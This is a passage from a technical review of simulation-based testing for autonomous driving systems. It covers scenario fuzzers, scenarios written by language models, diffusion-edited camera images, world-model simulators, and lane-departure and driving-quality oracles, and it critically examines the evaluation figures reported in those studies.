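Later studies often use AV-Fuzzer for comparison. Zhong, Kaiser and Ray (2021) introduced AutoFuzz in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*. *PAFOT* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti, 2024) and *SimADFuzz* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) each describe the tool named in the title.

| Fuzzer | What it alters | What it optimises |
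|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | Speeds and lane changes of two cars | Distance the ego vehicle has free, minus the distance it needs to stop |
| DriveFuzz | Other road users, puddles and weather | Driving-quality score |
| AutoFuzz | 11 to 47 settings for road users and surroundings | For collisions: impact speed, smallest distance, and whether the object is in the camera's view |
| PAFOT | Positions and speeds of two cars around the ego vehicle | Time to collision, smallest distance, safety distance and length of the run |
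| SimADFuzz | Ego vehicle's route, other vehicles, pedestrians and weather | Predicted chance of a violation, smallest distance, number of distinct violations, and predicted difficulty of the road |

AV-Fuzzer has the narrowest search. According to Kim and colleagues, who examined its code, its two cars always start in the same places, and it detects only collisions between vehicles. They calculate that it would miss 26 of their 34 bugs. It could not search for the puddle bug, because that bug involves no other vehicle and so there is no gap between vehicles to reduce.

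A fuzzer can also waste simulations on cars that are too far from the ego vehicle to affect it. PAFOT avoids this by using a grid of nine cells centred on the ego vehicle. Each instruction sends one of the other cars to one of the eight surrounding cells at a given speed, and cars may move only between neighbouring cells. The grid moves with the ego vehicle, so the other cars stay close enough to interfere with it.

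SimADFuzz lets vehicles drive freely but replaces those that barely moved or kept moving away from the ego vehicle. The paper also argues against reducing a whole run to totals and minimums. In its example, a car brakes for one vehicle at a junction with 5 metres to spare and then for another with 7, but the minimum distance records only the first encounter. SimADFuzz uses a transformer trained on 1,000 short simulations to estimate the chance of a violation from the sequence of positions, speeds and headings.

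AutoFuzz starts from a situation chosen by the tester, such as turning right behind a car that slows down. After each round of simulations, it retrains a small neural network to predict which scenarios will cause a new kind of violation. It then selects the most promising candidates, adjusts the weaker ones among them to raise their predicted chance of causing such a violation, and simulates them all.

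A small change in another vehicle's speed can determine whether the system under test crashes. In one scenario, the camera-guided network LBC followed a car that hid a pedestrian from view. LBC hit the pedestrian when the leading car travelled at 3 metres per second. It avoided the pedestrian at 4 metres per second, because the pedestrian came into view sooner, and at 2, because LBC was driving slowly enough to stop. AV-Fuzzer never found this collision because its search got stuck on a different one, in which LBC ran into the leading car.

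Zhong and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence in this literature on how much driving suffers when a system steers from images. They ran AutoFuzz for 700 simulations on each of three drivers and found 575 distinct violations by LBC, but only 80 and 70 by two rule-based drivers that receive the positions of other road users directly. One of those rule-based drivers had produced LBC's training data, so LBC was in effect a camera-guided imitation of it. For all three drivers, they counted a collision only if it happened in view of the front camera and the car was still moving. The large gap can't be attributed to vision alone, because LBC may also have imitated its teacher imperfectly.

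### Searching for missed and phantom obstacles

*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) presents SimsV, a fuzzer that checks the driving system's list of obstacles against the simulator's record. The researchers used it to test Apollo 7.0. The LGSVL simulator could not supply Apollo with radar data, so they tested the camera alone, lidar alone, and the two together.

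Apollo's perception software lists the obstacles it has detected about ten times a second. SimsV pairs these with the real ones, vehicles with vehicles and pedestrians with pedestrians, so that the total distance between paired obstacles is as small as possible. *Recall* is the share of real obstacles that Apollo detected, and *precision* is the share of its detections that were real. If a scene has four obstacles and Apollo lists three, two of them real, recall is 50% and precision is 67%. The paper mentions no maximum distance for a match. Without one, SimsV could pair a phantom car on one side of the road with a missed car on the other and count neither as an error.

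The fuzzer begins with ten scenes, each containing one obstacle. It adds, removes, swaps, moves or turns obstacles, or changes their speed, and runs each new scene for five seconds. One version keeps scenes that activate new neurons in Apollo's detection networks, and another keeps scenes in which Apollo misses more obstacles. Activating more neurons did not make Apollo miss more obstacles, so neuron activation was a poor substitute for counting misses directly.

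Detection was worst with the camera alone and best with both sensors. Even with both, recall was 60% or lower in half of the 300 rounds, so Apollo missed at least four in ten obstacles in those rounds. (The paper gives this as six in ten, which contradicts its definition of recall.) In the median round, Apollo detected vehicles in 80% of frames but pedestrians in only 30%. Phantom obstacles were less of a problem, as precision fell below 50% in 15 rounds.

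Pham and colleagues then let selected scenes run for up to 45 seconds to see whether these errors caused harm. From 1,200 rounds they found 11 with bad outcomes, eight of them collisions. In one, Apollo turned left into a deer that it never detected. In another, it detected a pedestrian in fewer than half the frames over four seconds, and reliably only in the last half-second, when it was too late to stop. A phantom obstacle caused one needless stop. The researchers extended only the scenes that looked dangerous, so the small number of bad outcomes doesn't mean that the other perception errors were harmless.

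### Scenarios written by language models

Fuzzers alter existing scenarios, but a language model can write a new one from a description. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reviewed 91 studies, 77 of them published since 2023. Of the 91, 33 use large language models, mostly versions of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. Diffusion models are also common. They turn random noise into realistic output step by step and can produce paths for several vehicles at once. One such system, RADE, lets the tester set the level of risk and adjusts each movement to fit a library of movements from real traffic.

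Language models usually fill in a structured description of the scenario, which ordinary software then converts into a file for the simulator. Text2Scenario, one of the systems in the survey, works this way. A tester might ask it for "a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van on a wet two-lane road".

1. The system gives the model its task, a dictionary of possible scenario elements (road layouts, weather, road users and so on), and some descriptions paired with correct answers.
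2. The model works through the request and selects elements from the dictionary, here a two-lane road, rain, a parked van and a crossing pedestrian.
3. It checks its answer against the original request.
4. The system compares several answers and keeps the one that occurs most often.
5. A conversion program looks up each element in a library of ready-made fragments and assembles them into a file in OpenSCENARIO, a standard format for simulated traffic.

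Building the file from ready-made fragments makes it more likely to run, but the tester can ask only for what the library contains. The vote in step 4 removes occasional mistakes, but it doesn't remove a misreading that the model makes every time. The request also leaves out details that may decide whether there is a crash, such as how far away the car is when the pedestrian steps out. Somebody still has to choose those numbers, so a scenario written this way may be most useful as a seed for a fuzzer.

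Other systems give the language model more freedom. In one described by Song and colleagues, the model writes code in Scenic, a programming language for scenarios. If the code fails, the system sends the error message back to the model to fix. The tester can also ask for changes after watching the simulation. In OmniTester, a separate language model checks whether the scenario matches the request.

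A scenario that runs may still be wrong. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that a model working only with text can write a coherent scenario whose movements are physically impossible. All the earlier reviews they compared identified a lack of standard measures of a scenario's quality or relevance.

### What a count of failures shows

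The number of failures a fuzzer finds depends heavily on how its developers treat duplicates. The 19 misbehaviours that DriveFuzz found with its score came from three bugs, all failures to avoid other road users. Kim and colleagues learned this by replaying recorded runs and tracing the causes by hand. That takes a lot of work, so other studies rely on automatic rules.

Yang and colleagues separate violations by time and place, with thresholds of 10 seconds and 30 metres, so the same mistake at two distant junctions counts twice. They tested InterFuser, which uses cameras and lidar, for six hours with each fuzzer. SimADFuzz found 35 distinct violations, DriveFuzz 18 and AV-Fuzzer 3. (The paper reports that SimADFuzz found 27 more than DriveFuzz, but these totals give 17.) Four of the 35 were collisions and 20 were lane violations. The paper describes the lane violations under two headings,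 crossing a solid line at a junction and crossing one while turning right, so all 20 may well come from one or two faults.

AutoFuzz compares the settings of the scenarios instead. It counts two violations as distinct if a large enough share of the settings differ, and a numerical setting differs only if the gap is large enough. Even a car's colour can count as a difference. When Zhong and colleagues varied the two thresholds, the number of distinct violations from 300 simulations ranged from 175 to zero. It fell to zero because the fuzzer also uses the rule to reject new scenarios, and under the strictest thresholds it could not find any that were different enough.

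A retraining experiment suggests that many of the distinct violations AutoFuzz found shared a cause. In each of four driving situations, the researchers ran a rule-based driver on 100 scenarios in which LBC had crashed. They then retrained LBC on camera images from the scenarios this driver completed, which numbered between 47 and 91 per situation. In each situation, the retrained LBC passed between 75 and 100 of another 100 scenarios that it had previously failed.

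Measures of diversity have similar problems. Yang and colleagues marked points every 5 metres along the roads of one CARLA town and calculated the share that the ego vehicle passed during testing. This *trajectory coverage* was 61.25% for SimADFuzz, 13.85% for DriveFuzz and 3.04% for AV-Fuzzer. Much of the difference arises because AV-Fuzzer never changes the ego vehicle's route and DriveFuzz changes it only when it moves to a new seed. Coverage also ignores what the other road users do, so a test with a hundred different cut-ins on the same street would score very little. Wide coverage probably raises the count of distinct violations too, because the rule for identifying duplicates depends partly on location.

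Removing duplicates still does not turn a count into a rate. The failure rate on the road is

rate = Σ p(s) × f(s),

where p(s) is how often scenario s occurs in real traffic, f(s) is the chance that the system fails in it, and the sum runs over all scenarios. A fuzzer replaces p(s) with its own choice of scenarios, and the search keeps shifting that choice towards failure.

The PAFOT experiments show how large the effect can be. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues tested CARLA's built-in driver on the same road with three generators.

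| Generator | Scenarios | Collisions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAFOT | 4,945 | 3,981 | 81% |
| AV-Fuzzer | 4,327 | 2,438 | 56% |
| Random | 4,000 | 997 | 25% |

The driver was the same throughout, so the differences come from the generators. PAFOT also searches more intensively around promising scenarios, which probably adds near-copies of crashes it has already found. Even the 25% from random testing does not estimate the risk on the road, because real drivers do not change speed and lane at random.

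In principle, testers could correct for this by weighting each scenario. If one type made up half of the tests but only one in 100,000 real journeys, each failure in it should count as 1/50,000 of a failure. But testers would need to know how often each scenario occurs in traffic, and dangerous ones are scarce in recorded data, as Zhou and colleagues point out. They would also need to know how likely the fuzzer was to generate each scenario, which is hard to calculate when every round depends on the results of the last. Weighting also cannot account for failures in scenarios that the fuzzer never tried.

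Saved failures can also mislead when developers use them to compare two versions of their software. The fuzzer saved only scenarios that the old version failed, so a new version can hardly do worse on them. LBC's improvement after retraining has this limitation, because the researchers measured it only on scenarios that the original network had failed. They would also have had to test the retrained network on scenarios that the original had passed to find out whether it had acquired new faults.

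## Generating what the camera sees

The generators described so far change what happens in the simulated world. A tester can also change only the picture that reaches the driving software, leaving the road, traffic and physics as they are. A network that handles a bend on a sunny afternoon may lose the lane at night or in a desert, and most simulators offer few such conditions. Udacity's simulator has day and night, rain, snow and fog. Earlier tools such as DeepTest and DeepRoad altered stored images, so the network's steering had no effect on the next image.

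Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, moved the alteration inside the closed loop. Their software intercepts each camera image, redraws it to show, say, a dust storm, and passes the new version to the system under test. The system's steering command then moves the car in the original simulator, which still calculates the car's position and detects collisions, so the oracle works as before.

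### Three ways to redraw a scene

The new images come from diffusion models, guided by a written description. The researchers compared three methods:

- *Instruction editing* gives a model called InstructPix2Pix the camera image and an instruction such as "change season to autumn". Too much weight on the instruction distorts the road, and too much weight on the original leaves the scene almost unchanged.
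- *Inpainting* uses Stable Diffusion to repaint everything except the road. The simulator knows which pixels belong to the road, so it can supply an exact mask. Because the road keeps its original pixels, a night scene may contain a road lit for daytime.
- *Inpainting with refinement* adds noise to the inpainted picture. Another model, ControlNet, then removes the noise, guided by the description and by the outlines in the original image. This blends the road with its new surroundings, but the model can now alter the road too.

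### Checking that the road survived

A diffusion model may bend the road or add a junction, so Baresi and colleagues check every altered image. A separate network marks the road pixels in the original and altered images. A program then scores the similarity of the two road shapes from 0 to 1 and discards the altered image if the score is below 0.9. The check rejected about 48% of the images from instruction editing, 12% of those from inpainting with refinement and less than 1% of those from plain inpainting, which gives the paper's validity range of 52% to 99%. Plain inpainting passes so often largely because it never alters the road.

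To test the check, the researchers showed people 108 pairs of original and altered images and asked whether both images in each pair showed the same road. The check had accepted half of the pairs. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs.

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the image | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the image | 16 | 20 |

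The paper reports a false positive rate of 3%, which is 3 of all 87 pairs. Testers would probably care more about the share of bad images that pass the check, which was 3 of 23, or 13%. The check also rejected 16 of the 64 good images, but this only wastes time.

### A student network for closed-loop speed

The diffusion models take 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image. They also generate each frame independently, so a building may change or vanish from one frame to the next. Baresi and colleagues solved both problems by training a small, fast network, a CycleGAN, to imitate the diffusion model's output. They trained a separate CycleGAN for each combination of driving condition and editing method, using 2,000 pairs of images.

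A student takes about 12 milliseconds per image. A test run of 2,000 simulation steps took 16.0 minutes with a student, 15.7 minutes with unaltered images, and 53 to 77 minutes with a diffusion model. The student's 2% increase over the unaltered run is small partly because each step already took almost half a second without it. In CARLA, where the student redrew three larger images per step, the increase was 20%. Neither figure includes training, which took more than 150 hours of graphics-card time for 36 students.

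The student model redraws the whole image, so it can alter the road even if it was trained on inpainted images that left the road unchanged. The check therefore has to run during the drive as well.

### What the altered images exposed

The researchers tested four lane-keeping networks, including DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, in nine conditions with each of the three editing methods, for a total of 108 simulations. They counted 600 failures, all collisions or departures from the lane, which is about 20 times the 31 found under the simulator's own conditions. The conditions least like the training images (dust storm, forest and night) accounted for 363 of the 600.

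| Editing method | Images rejected by the check | Failures in 36 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 92 |

More than two thirds of the failures came from instruction editing, whose images human raters found the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of realism may have misled the networks. The two inpainting methods are a better guide to how the networks would cope with new surroundings, and they produced fewer than three failures per simulation. The comparison with the simulator's own conditions also favors the generated images, because Udacity has only a handful of conditions and the baseline probably involved far fewer runs.

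There is some evidence that the altered images exposed real weaknesses. When the researchers retrained the networks on a mix of original and altered images, failures in the simulator's own conditions fell by 35% on average, and by up to 82% in fog. Extra training might have helped a little even without the altered images.

The team also tested the method on InterFuser in ten CARLA scenarios with traffic. InterFuser committed no infractions on the unaltered images, but with altered ones it ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles. The inpainting preserved vehicles, pedestrians, signs and traffic lights as well as the road, and the check compared the shape of each. But a traffic light has the same shape whether it is red or green. If a student network washed out the red lamp, the image would still pass the check, and the oracle would count running the light as a failure by InterFuser. The researchers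 also left the lidar data unchanged, so InterFuser received clear laser measurements even when the images showed a dust storm.

### When an altered image is a fair test

An altered image has *semantic validity* if it requires the same driving as the original. For lane-keeping, Baresi and colleagues say the road must keep its direction, lanes, length and width. The oracle measures the car against the original road, so if the altered image shows a different road, a network can follow that road perfectly and still fail.

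Suppose an edit widens an 8-metre road by 10%, all on the left side. If the check simply divided the overlap of the two road shapes by their combined area, the image would score 1/1.1, or 0.91, and pass. But the apparent middle of the road has moved 40 centimetres to the left, so a network that steers for the middle will drive that far off course, which could turn a passed driving test into a failed one if the car is near the edge of the lane.

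An invented junction is harder to judge. A side road in the distance covers few pixels, so it may hardly affect the score. Whether the image is still valid can also depend on the system being tested. A lane-keeping network should carry straight on regardless, so the image is arguably still valid for that task. InterFuser, however, has to give way at junctions, so it might reasonably slow down for one that does not exist in the simulator.

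Snow passes the check easily because the road keeps its shape, but the simulated tyres still grip as they would on dry asphalt. By Driver.AI's speed formula, a 50-metre bend allows 71 km/h on dry asphalt but only about 40 km/h on packed snow, with a friction coefficient of perhaps 0.25. A car that took the bend at 60 km/h would pass the test but slide off a real snowy road. A failure would be more informative than a pass. If the car left the lane because the network couldn't find it under the painted snow, the failure would still count despite the unrealistically good grip.

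Baresi and colleagues excluded snow and rain for this reason, although they kept "winter", which an image model may well depict with snow. Other researchers are less strict. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) expect DAVE-2's output to stay almost the same after Stable Diffusion adds snow or narrows the lane. *CLAP* (2026) uses a newer image editor to add rain to recorded scenes and still treats the original path as correct.

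An edit can also change what is on the road. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes another diffusion-based tool and reports that human reviewers found roads preserved in 98.9% of cases and vehicles in all 24, but pedestrians in only 11 of 13. The sample is tiny, but the problem is serious, because if a system hits a pedestrian whom the editor erased from its camera image, the crash is not evidence of a weakness in its vision.

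### Convincing images with the wrong label

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, examined the same problem in image classifiers. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's task. A valid input may have a different label from the original, and it may look unrealistic, since a crudely edited image of a dog may still be recognisable as a dog.

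In one study, 220 people labelled images that five test generators had made from handwritten digits, house numbers and photographs. Automated checks accepted 84% of the images and matched people's judgments 78% of the time. But on average only 38% of the valid house-number images still showed the original digit. For one generator the figure was 9%, because it often turned fives into other convincing digits. The test then marked the classifier wrong for reading the new digit correctly. The equivalent in driving is a convincing image in which the road bends the opposite way from the original, so a system that follows the road is marked wrong.

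The automated checks used neural networks that had learned to reconstruct the training images, and rejected any image the networks reconstructed badly. This measures how unfamiliar an image is, which is a poor guide to whether it is valid. The checks accepted photographs that people saw as meaningless patchworks. They also rejected almost all of one generator's black-and-white house numbers, though people accepted 61% of them. A tester who wants to know how a system copes with unfamiliar scenes would lose some of the most useful images. Baresi and colleagues' check avoids this problem by comparing each image with its original.

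Images generated by diffusion models still need such checks, and a good result on one subject is weak evidence of a good result on another. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) found that diffusion models preserved the label of more than 86% of pizza images but only about half of teddy bear images.

### Simulators built from recorded drives

Testers can build a scene from a real drive instead of making an artificial one look more realistic. Bojarski and colleagues' recorded-video simulator treated the ground as flat, but newer ones reconstruct the street in three dimensions. They usually do this by *Gaussian splatting*, which represents the scene as many small, semi-transparent coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until the view from each recorded camera position matches the recorded frame, and can then render the view from a new position.

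*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed a 450-metre residential street in Munich in this way. CARLA moved the car, and the reconstruction supplied the camera images for a DAVE-2 network that had also driven the real street in a converted Volkswagen Passat. The reconstruction was much closer to the real recording than CARLA's own graphics were, as measured by Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ (37.7 versus 245.9).

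The researchers also compared how the car drove. It completed the street in all three real runs and all three reconstructed ones, but with CARLA's own graphics it failed every time, after about a fifth of the route. In the reconstruction, however, 67% of the car's recorded positions were an average of half a metre outside a driving corridor that the real car never left. An oracle with a strict limit on lane position could have marked the reconstructed runs as failures even though the car completed the street. The scene contained parked cars but no moving traffic.

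NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator is built for larger tests. A reconstruction supplies its camera images, while a separate ground surface and map let it detect collisions and departures from the road (*OpenLongTail*, 2026). *Lao Siji* (2026) presents a driving system adapted from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, and tests it in AlpaSim and two other simulators based on reconstructed scenes. In the AlpaSim runs, the other road users repeat their recorded movements, so if the system brakes where the original driver did not, the car behind will not react. *Instant NuRec* (2026) describes a network that turns a short recording into a usable reconstructed scene in seconds rather than hours, with some loss of quality.

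### Leaving the recorded path

A reconstruction becomes less reliable as the car moves away from the path of the recording, because no camera recorded the view from there. Waymo (2026), announcing its own learned simulator, describes "visual breakdowns" when the simulated route differs too much from the original. This is a problem for testing, since many failures begin when the car departs from the path that a human driver took safely. Similarly, if the recording car saw only one side of a van, the reconstruction has no data for the other side. *RECAST* (2026) warns that the resulting artefacts can interfere with the system under test, and fills in the missing sides with a generative model.

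*World models* are meant to overcome this limit. They are neural networks that have learned from video to generate what a camera would see next, so they can produce views that nobody recorded. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents one trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. The model starts from a single real image and a text description of the weather and lighting. At each step, AlpaSim calculates where the car and the other road users are and draws the lanes as lines and the vehicles as boxes. The world model turns this drawing into realistic camera images, using its recent frames as a guide to how things should look.

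The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, or 533 milliseconds of video. The driving software has to plan a path for that whole period before it receives new images, and at 50 km/h the car travels 7.4 metres in that time. If the car reacts late to a pedestrian, the simulator may therefore be partly the cause.

NVIDIA replayed the same drives through the world model OmniDreams and through a reconstruction, and compared the images with real footage. Near the recorded path, the two were about equally realistic. Further away, the reconstruction deteriorated quickly, while the world model stayed much more stable. But world models deteriorate as a run goes on. Over a 20-second run, OmniDreams's Fréchet Video Distance, a measure of how far generated video departs from real video, rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes why simulation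 is difficult once the car leaves the recorded path, because the driving model then makes decisions from generated images and the world model builds on its own earlier output.

### Whether a generated world follows commands

In a useful test, the generated video must look realistic and the world must respond correctly when the car steers or brakes. *WorldLens* (2025) therefore runs trained driving models on both generated and real video and measures how much their planned paths differ between the two. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) tested the response more directly by giving two world models, Vista and Epona, 400 driving commands each and using another network to work out from the generated video how the car had moved.

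| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time for which that average stayed within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced the more realistic video but followed commands less well. This shows that greater realism doesn't guarantee better command-following, but two models are too few to show how often this happens. The measuring network was off by 0.77 metres on real video, which is less than the gap between the models.

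Oefinger and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. World models learn from recordings of people driving, and people seldom steer towards a ditch or brake for no reason. A faulty driving system may do both, which takes the world model into situations rarely found in its training data. The researchers propose that developers state the conditions and run length for which a world model is valid, detect when a test goes beyond them, and show that the model's results match real driving before anyone uses them as evidence of safety.

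OmniDreams should be less prone to this error than Vista or Epona, because AlpaSim tracks the car's position and gives the world model the lane geometry. If the images still drift from that geometry, the result is another form of semantic invalidity, in which the system steers by the lanes in the images while the oracle measures its driving against the lanes in AlpaSim.

NVIDIA's main evidence that OmniDreams can stand in for reality is a comparison in 501 recorded scenes. Four driving models drove each scene for 20 seconds, once with images from the reconstruction and once with images from OmniDreams, and their ranking by collisions and departures from the road was the same. This is weaker evidence than it seems because three of the four were the same model, Alpamayo 1.5, with four, two or one cameras, so their order was easy to predict. The test also compared OmniDreams with the reconstruction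 rather than with a real car. To keep the reconstruction reliable as a reference, NVIDIA counted an incident only if the car was within 4 metres of the recorded path, so a car that swerved 5 metres off that path and then hit something would not have counted as a failure in either simulator.

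## Leaving the lane as the definition of failure

Most of the road tests described so far use the same oracle, the out-of-bounds (OOB) rule. At every time step, the test software calculates what share of the car's area, seen from above, lies outside its lane. The run fails if this share ever exceeds a threshold, which the contest organisers call the OOB tolerance.

### What the threshold means on the road

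A share of a car's area is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into a distance. Take a car 2 metres wide that drives parallel to a lane 4 metres wide. In the middle of the lane, it has a metre of free space on each side. If it moves sideways by d metres, the first metre uses up the free space and the rest puts part of the car over the line. For values of d between 1 and 3,

share outside = (d − 1) / 2, so d = 1 + 2 × share outside.

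| Share outside | Distance from lane centre | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 m | 2023 and 2024 contests, DAVE-2 |
| 15% | 1.3 m | Frenilla |
| 30% | 1.6 m | Frenilla |
| 50% | 2.0 m | Example in the 2023 contest report |
| 85% | 2.7 m | 2021, 2023 and 2024 contests, BeamNG.AI |
| 95% | 2.9 m | Longer sessions of the 2021 contest |

Now suppose a second car of the same width is coming the other way in the middle of its own 4-metre lane. Its near side is one metre from the dividing line, so the cars collide once the ego vehicle is a metre over that line, which corresponds to 50%. At a tolerance of 85%, the ego vehicle can go up to 1.7 metres over the line and still pass the test.

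The conversion works only while the car is parallel to the lane. When a car leaves at an angle, one corner crosses first, and a corner has very little area. If a 4.5-metre car leaves its lane at 20 degrees and its front corner is half a metre over the line, only about 4% of its area is outside. A test with a 10% threshold would still pass this run, although the corner could hit a cyclist.

The rule also doesn't depend on how long the car stays outside the lane. At a tolerance of 85%, a run fails if 86% of the car is outside for a fraction of a second, but passes if 84% is outside for a minute. *scenoRITA* (2021) describes a test generator for Apollo with a separate oracle for driving between two lanes for too long.

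### Why failure counts from different studies don't compare

If 40% of a car leaves the lane, the run fails under both of Frenilla's thresholds but passes in the contests with BeamNG.AI. Frenilla's stricter threshold may come from reading the contest's rule backwards. Blattner and colleagues require at least 85% of the car to stay inside the lane, whereas the contest fails a run when more than 85% is outside. For the example car, these two limits differ by 1.4 metres.

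*Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* uses a threshold of 95% and attributes it to the 2023 contest, but the contest report by Biagiola and colleagues gives no such threshold for either driver. In another experiment, the same paper replaces the car with a point and fails the run if the point strays more than 4.40 units from the road. The researchers chose that limit so that random search would find a failure in fewer than one in five attempts of 300 tests each. The limit makes the task hard enough to compare search algorithms, but it isn't based on the distance from the road at which a car would be in danger.

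The contest's two drivers are also harder to compare because their failure thresholds differ. BeamNG.AI fails only when its 2-metre-wide car is at least 1.7 metres over the line, whereas 20 centimetres is enough for DAVE-2. BeamNG.AI still failed more often, probably in part because of its higher speed limit.

In their report on the 2025 contest, Birchler and colleagues explain that all tests within one SensoDat collection use the same oracle definition, but "failed" may mean something different in another collection. Researchers could avoid much of this confusion by publishing the largest share of the car that was outside the lane in each run, so readers could apply their own threshold. Peltomäki and colleagues already calculate this number because WOGAN uses it as its fitness.

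### Distance from the lane centre

A common alternative is *cross-track error*, the distance between the centre of the car and the centre line of its route. For the example car, the share outside the lane stays at zero until the car is a full metre off-centre, while cross-track error distinguishes a car 10 centimetres off-centre from one 90 centimetres off.

Cross-track error depends on how the test software represents the route. The route is often a list of waypoints, and the software measures the car's distance from the line between two consecutive ones. If it joins waypoints 10 metres apart with straight lines, a car exactly in the middle of its lane on a bend with a 20-metre radius can appear to be more than 60 centimetres off-centre.

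Blattner and colleagues object that a large distance from the centre of the lane can be a sign of good driving. Skilled drivers move to the outside before a bend and then turn in, which makes the turn less sharp. A generator that rewards distance from the centre may therefore favour roads on which the car drives well. The objection is stronger on an empty test road than in traffic, where a driver who uses the full width of the lane leaves little room for error.

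### Choosing measures of driving quality

Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, looked for measures that would detect poor driving before the car crashed or left its lane. They searched 281 papers on human driving, including studies of drowsy and distracted drivers, and found 126 measures. They removed those that needed other road users, several lanes or traffic signs, because their version of Udacity's simulator had only one car following one lane. They also dropped some duplicates and rarely used measures, which left 26.

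Next, they compared the measures with human judgment. They recorded drives by DAVE-2 and by deliberately damaged copies of it on Udacity's three tracks, and cut the recordings into videos of 10 to 15 seconds. 63 people with driving licences each watched 11 videos and rated the quality of the driving from 1 (very low) to 5 (excellent). The table shows how some of the measures correlated with the average ratings. A negative number means that higher values of the measure went with worse ratings.

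| Measure | Lake | Jungle | Mountain | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | −0.75 | −0.43 | −0.69 | −0.64 |
| Number of line crossings | −0.39 | −0.56 | −0.75 | −0.54 |
| Largest distance from lane centre | −0.70 | −0.07 | −0.64 | −0.47 |
| Variation in braking | −0.44 | −0.57 | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| Average steering angle | −0.55 | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

The average distance from the lane centre matched the ratings better than any other measure, including the largest distance. This weakens the case for the OOB rule, which depends entirely on the worst moment of a run. But the road was empty, so the raters had little to judge except the car's position, and the result may not hold in traffic.

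The relationship between some measures and people's ratings depended on the track. On the gentle Lake track, people rated the driving worse when the car steered more, but on the narrow, twisting Jungle track they rated it better. A fixed limit on steering would therefore penalise good driving on the Jungle track.

The raters often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, most groups scored between 0.2 and 0.4. Jahangirova and colleagues discarded two groups that scored lower.

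### Turning measures into a verdict

Their oracle passes a section of road only if every chosen measure stays at or below its threshold. The researchers set each threshold to the highest value they recorded while a healthy network drove, so the healthy network passes every section.

One section where the healthy network drives badly can make a threshold too lenient. Suppose the healthy network's largest distance from the lane centre is 0.4 metres in one section, 0.5 in another and 0.9 in a third. The threshold is then 0.9, and a faulty network that strays by 0.8 metres in every section passes. If the tester accepts a false alarm in the third section, the threshold drops to 0.5 and the faulty network fails. Jahangirova and colleagues used a program to choose the sections in which to accept false alarms, so that the threshold would catch as much faulty driving as possible.

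### Testing an oracle with faulty drivers

To test an oracle, researchers need driving systems known to be faulty. *Mutation testing* creates them by deliberately introducing faults into working software. Each faulty copy is a *mutant*, and a test that detects the fault "kills" it. In a neural network, the fault might be disturbed weights, missing neurons or corrupted training data. A good oracle should pass the original and fail the mutants.

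Jahangirova and colleagues made 50 mutants of DAVE-2 and 50 of Chauffeur. They set aside 39 that crashed or crossed a line, because any reasonable oracle would catch those. The other 61 never crossed a line, so they would have passed the OOB rule at any threshold. That 61% can't be taken as the rule's miss rate for faults in general, because the researchers had tuned some of them to avoid crashes.

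They set the thresholds on DAVE-2 and its mutants, then tested the oracle on the healthy Chauffeur network and its 33 remaining mutants on the same track. These are some of the results:

| Measures in the oracle | False alarms in 28 sections with healthy Chauffeur | Chauffeur mutants caught, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 |
| 2, stricter thresholds | 2 | 33 |
| 5 | 0 | 21 |
| 7 | 0 | 24 |

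The result with seven measures is more useful than the one that caught all 33 mutants, because it caught 24 of them (73%) without a false alarm. The oracle that caught all 33 had a false alarm rate of only 7%, but the researchers counted a mutant as caught if it failed in even one section, and healthy Chauffeur failed in two. By that standard, healthy Chauffeur would also have counted as faulty.

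That result depended heavily on the settings. The researchers had set the seven-measure oracle to allow one false alarm with DAVE-2. When they allowed none, the thresholds caught all 33 mutants but also failed healthy Chauffeur in 11 of the 28 sections. A tester with a new driving system would not know in advance which setting would work.

The poor result with one measure doesn't show how well cross-track error would work alone. That measure was variation in braking, because the researchers added measures in order of how much independent information they provided. The largest distance from the lane centre was added second.

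A mutant may still drive well, because a fault in the network does not always make its driving worse. The human raters saw only DAVE-2 and its mutants, so their ratings cannot show whether the Chauffeur mutants drove acceptably. If some did, the oracle was wrong to fail them. Software testers call a mutant that behaves just like the original an *equivalent mutant*, and no general procedure can identify all of them.

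### Faults in the messages between modules

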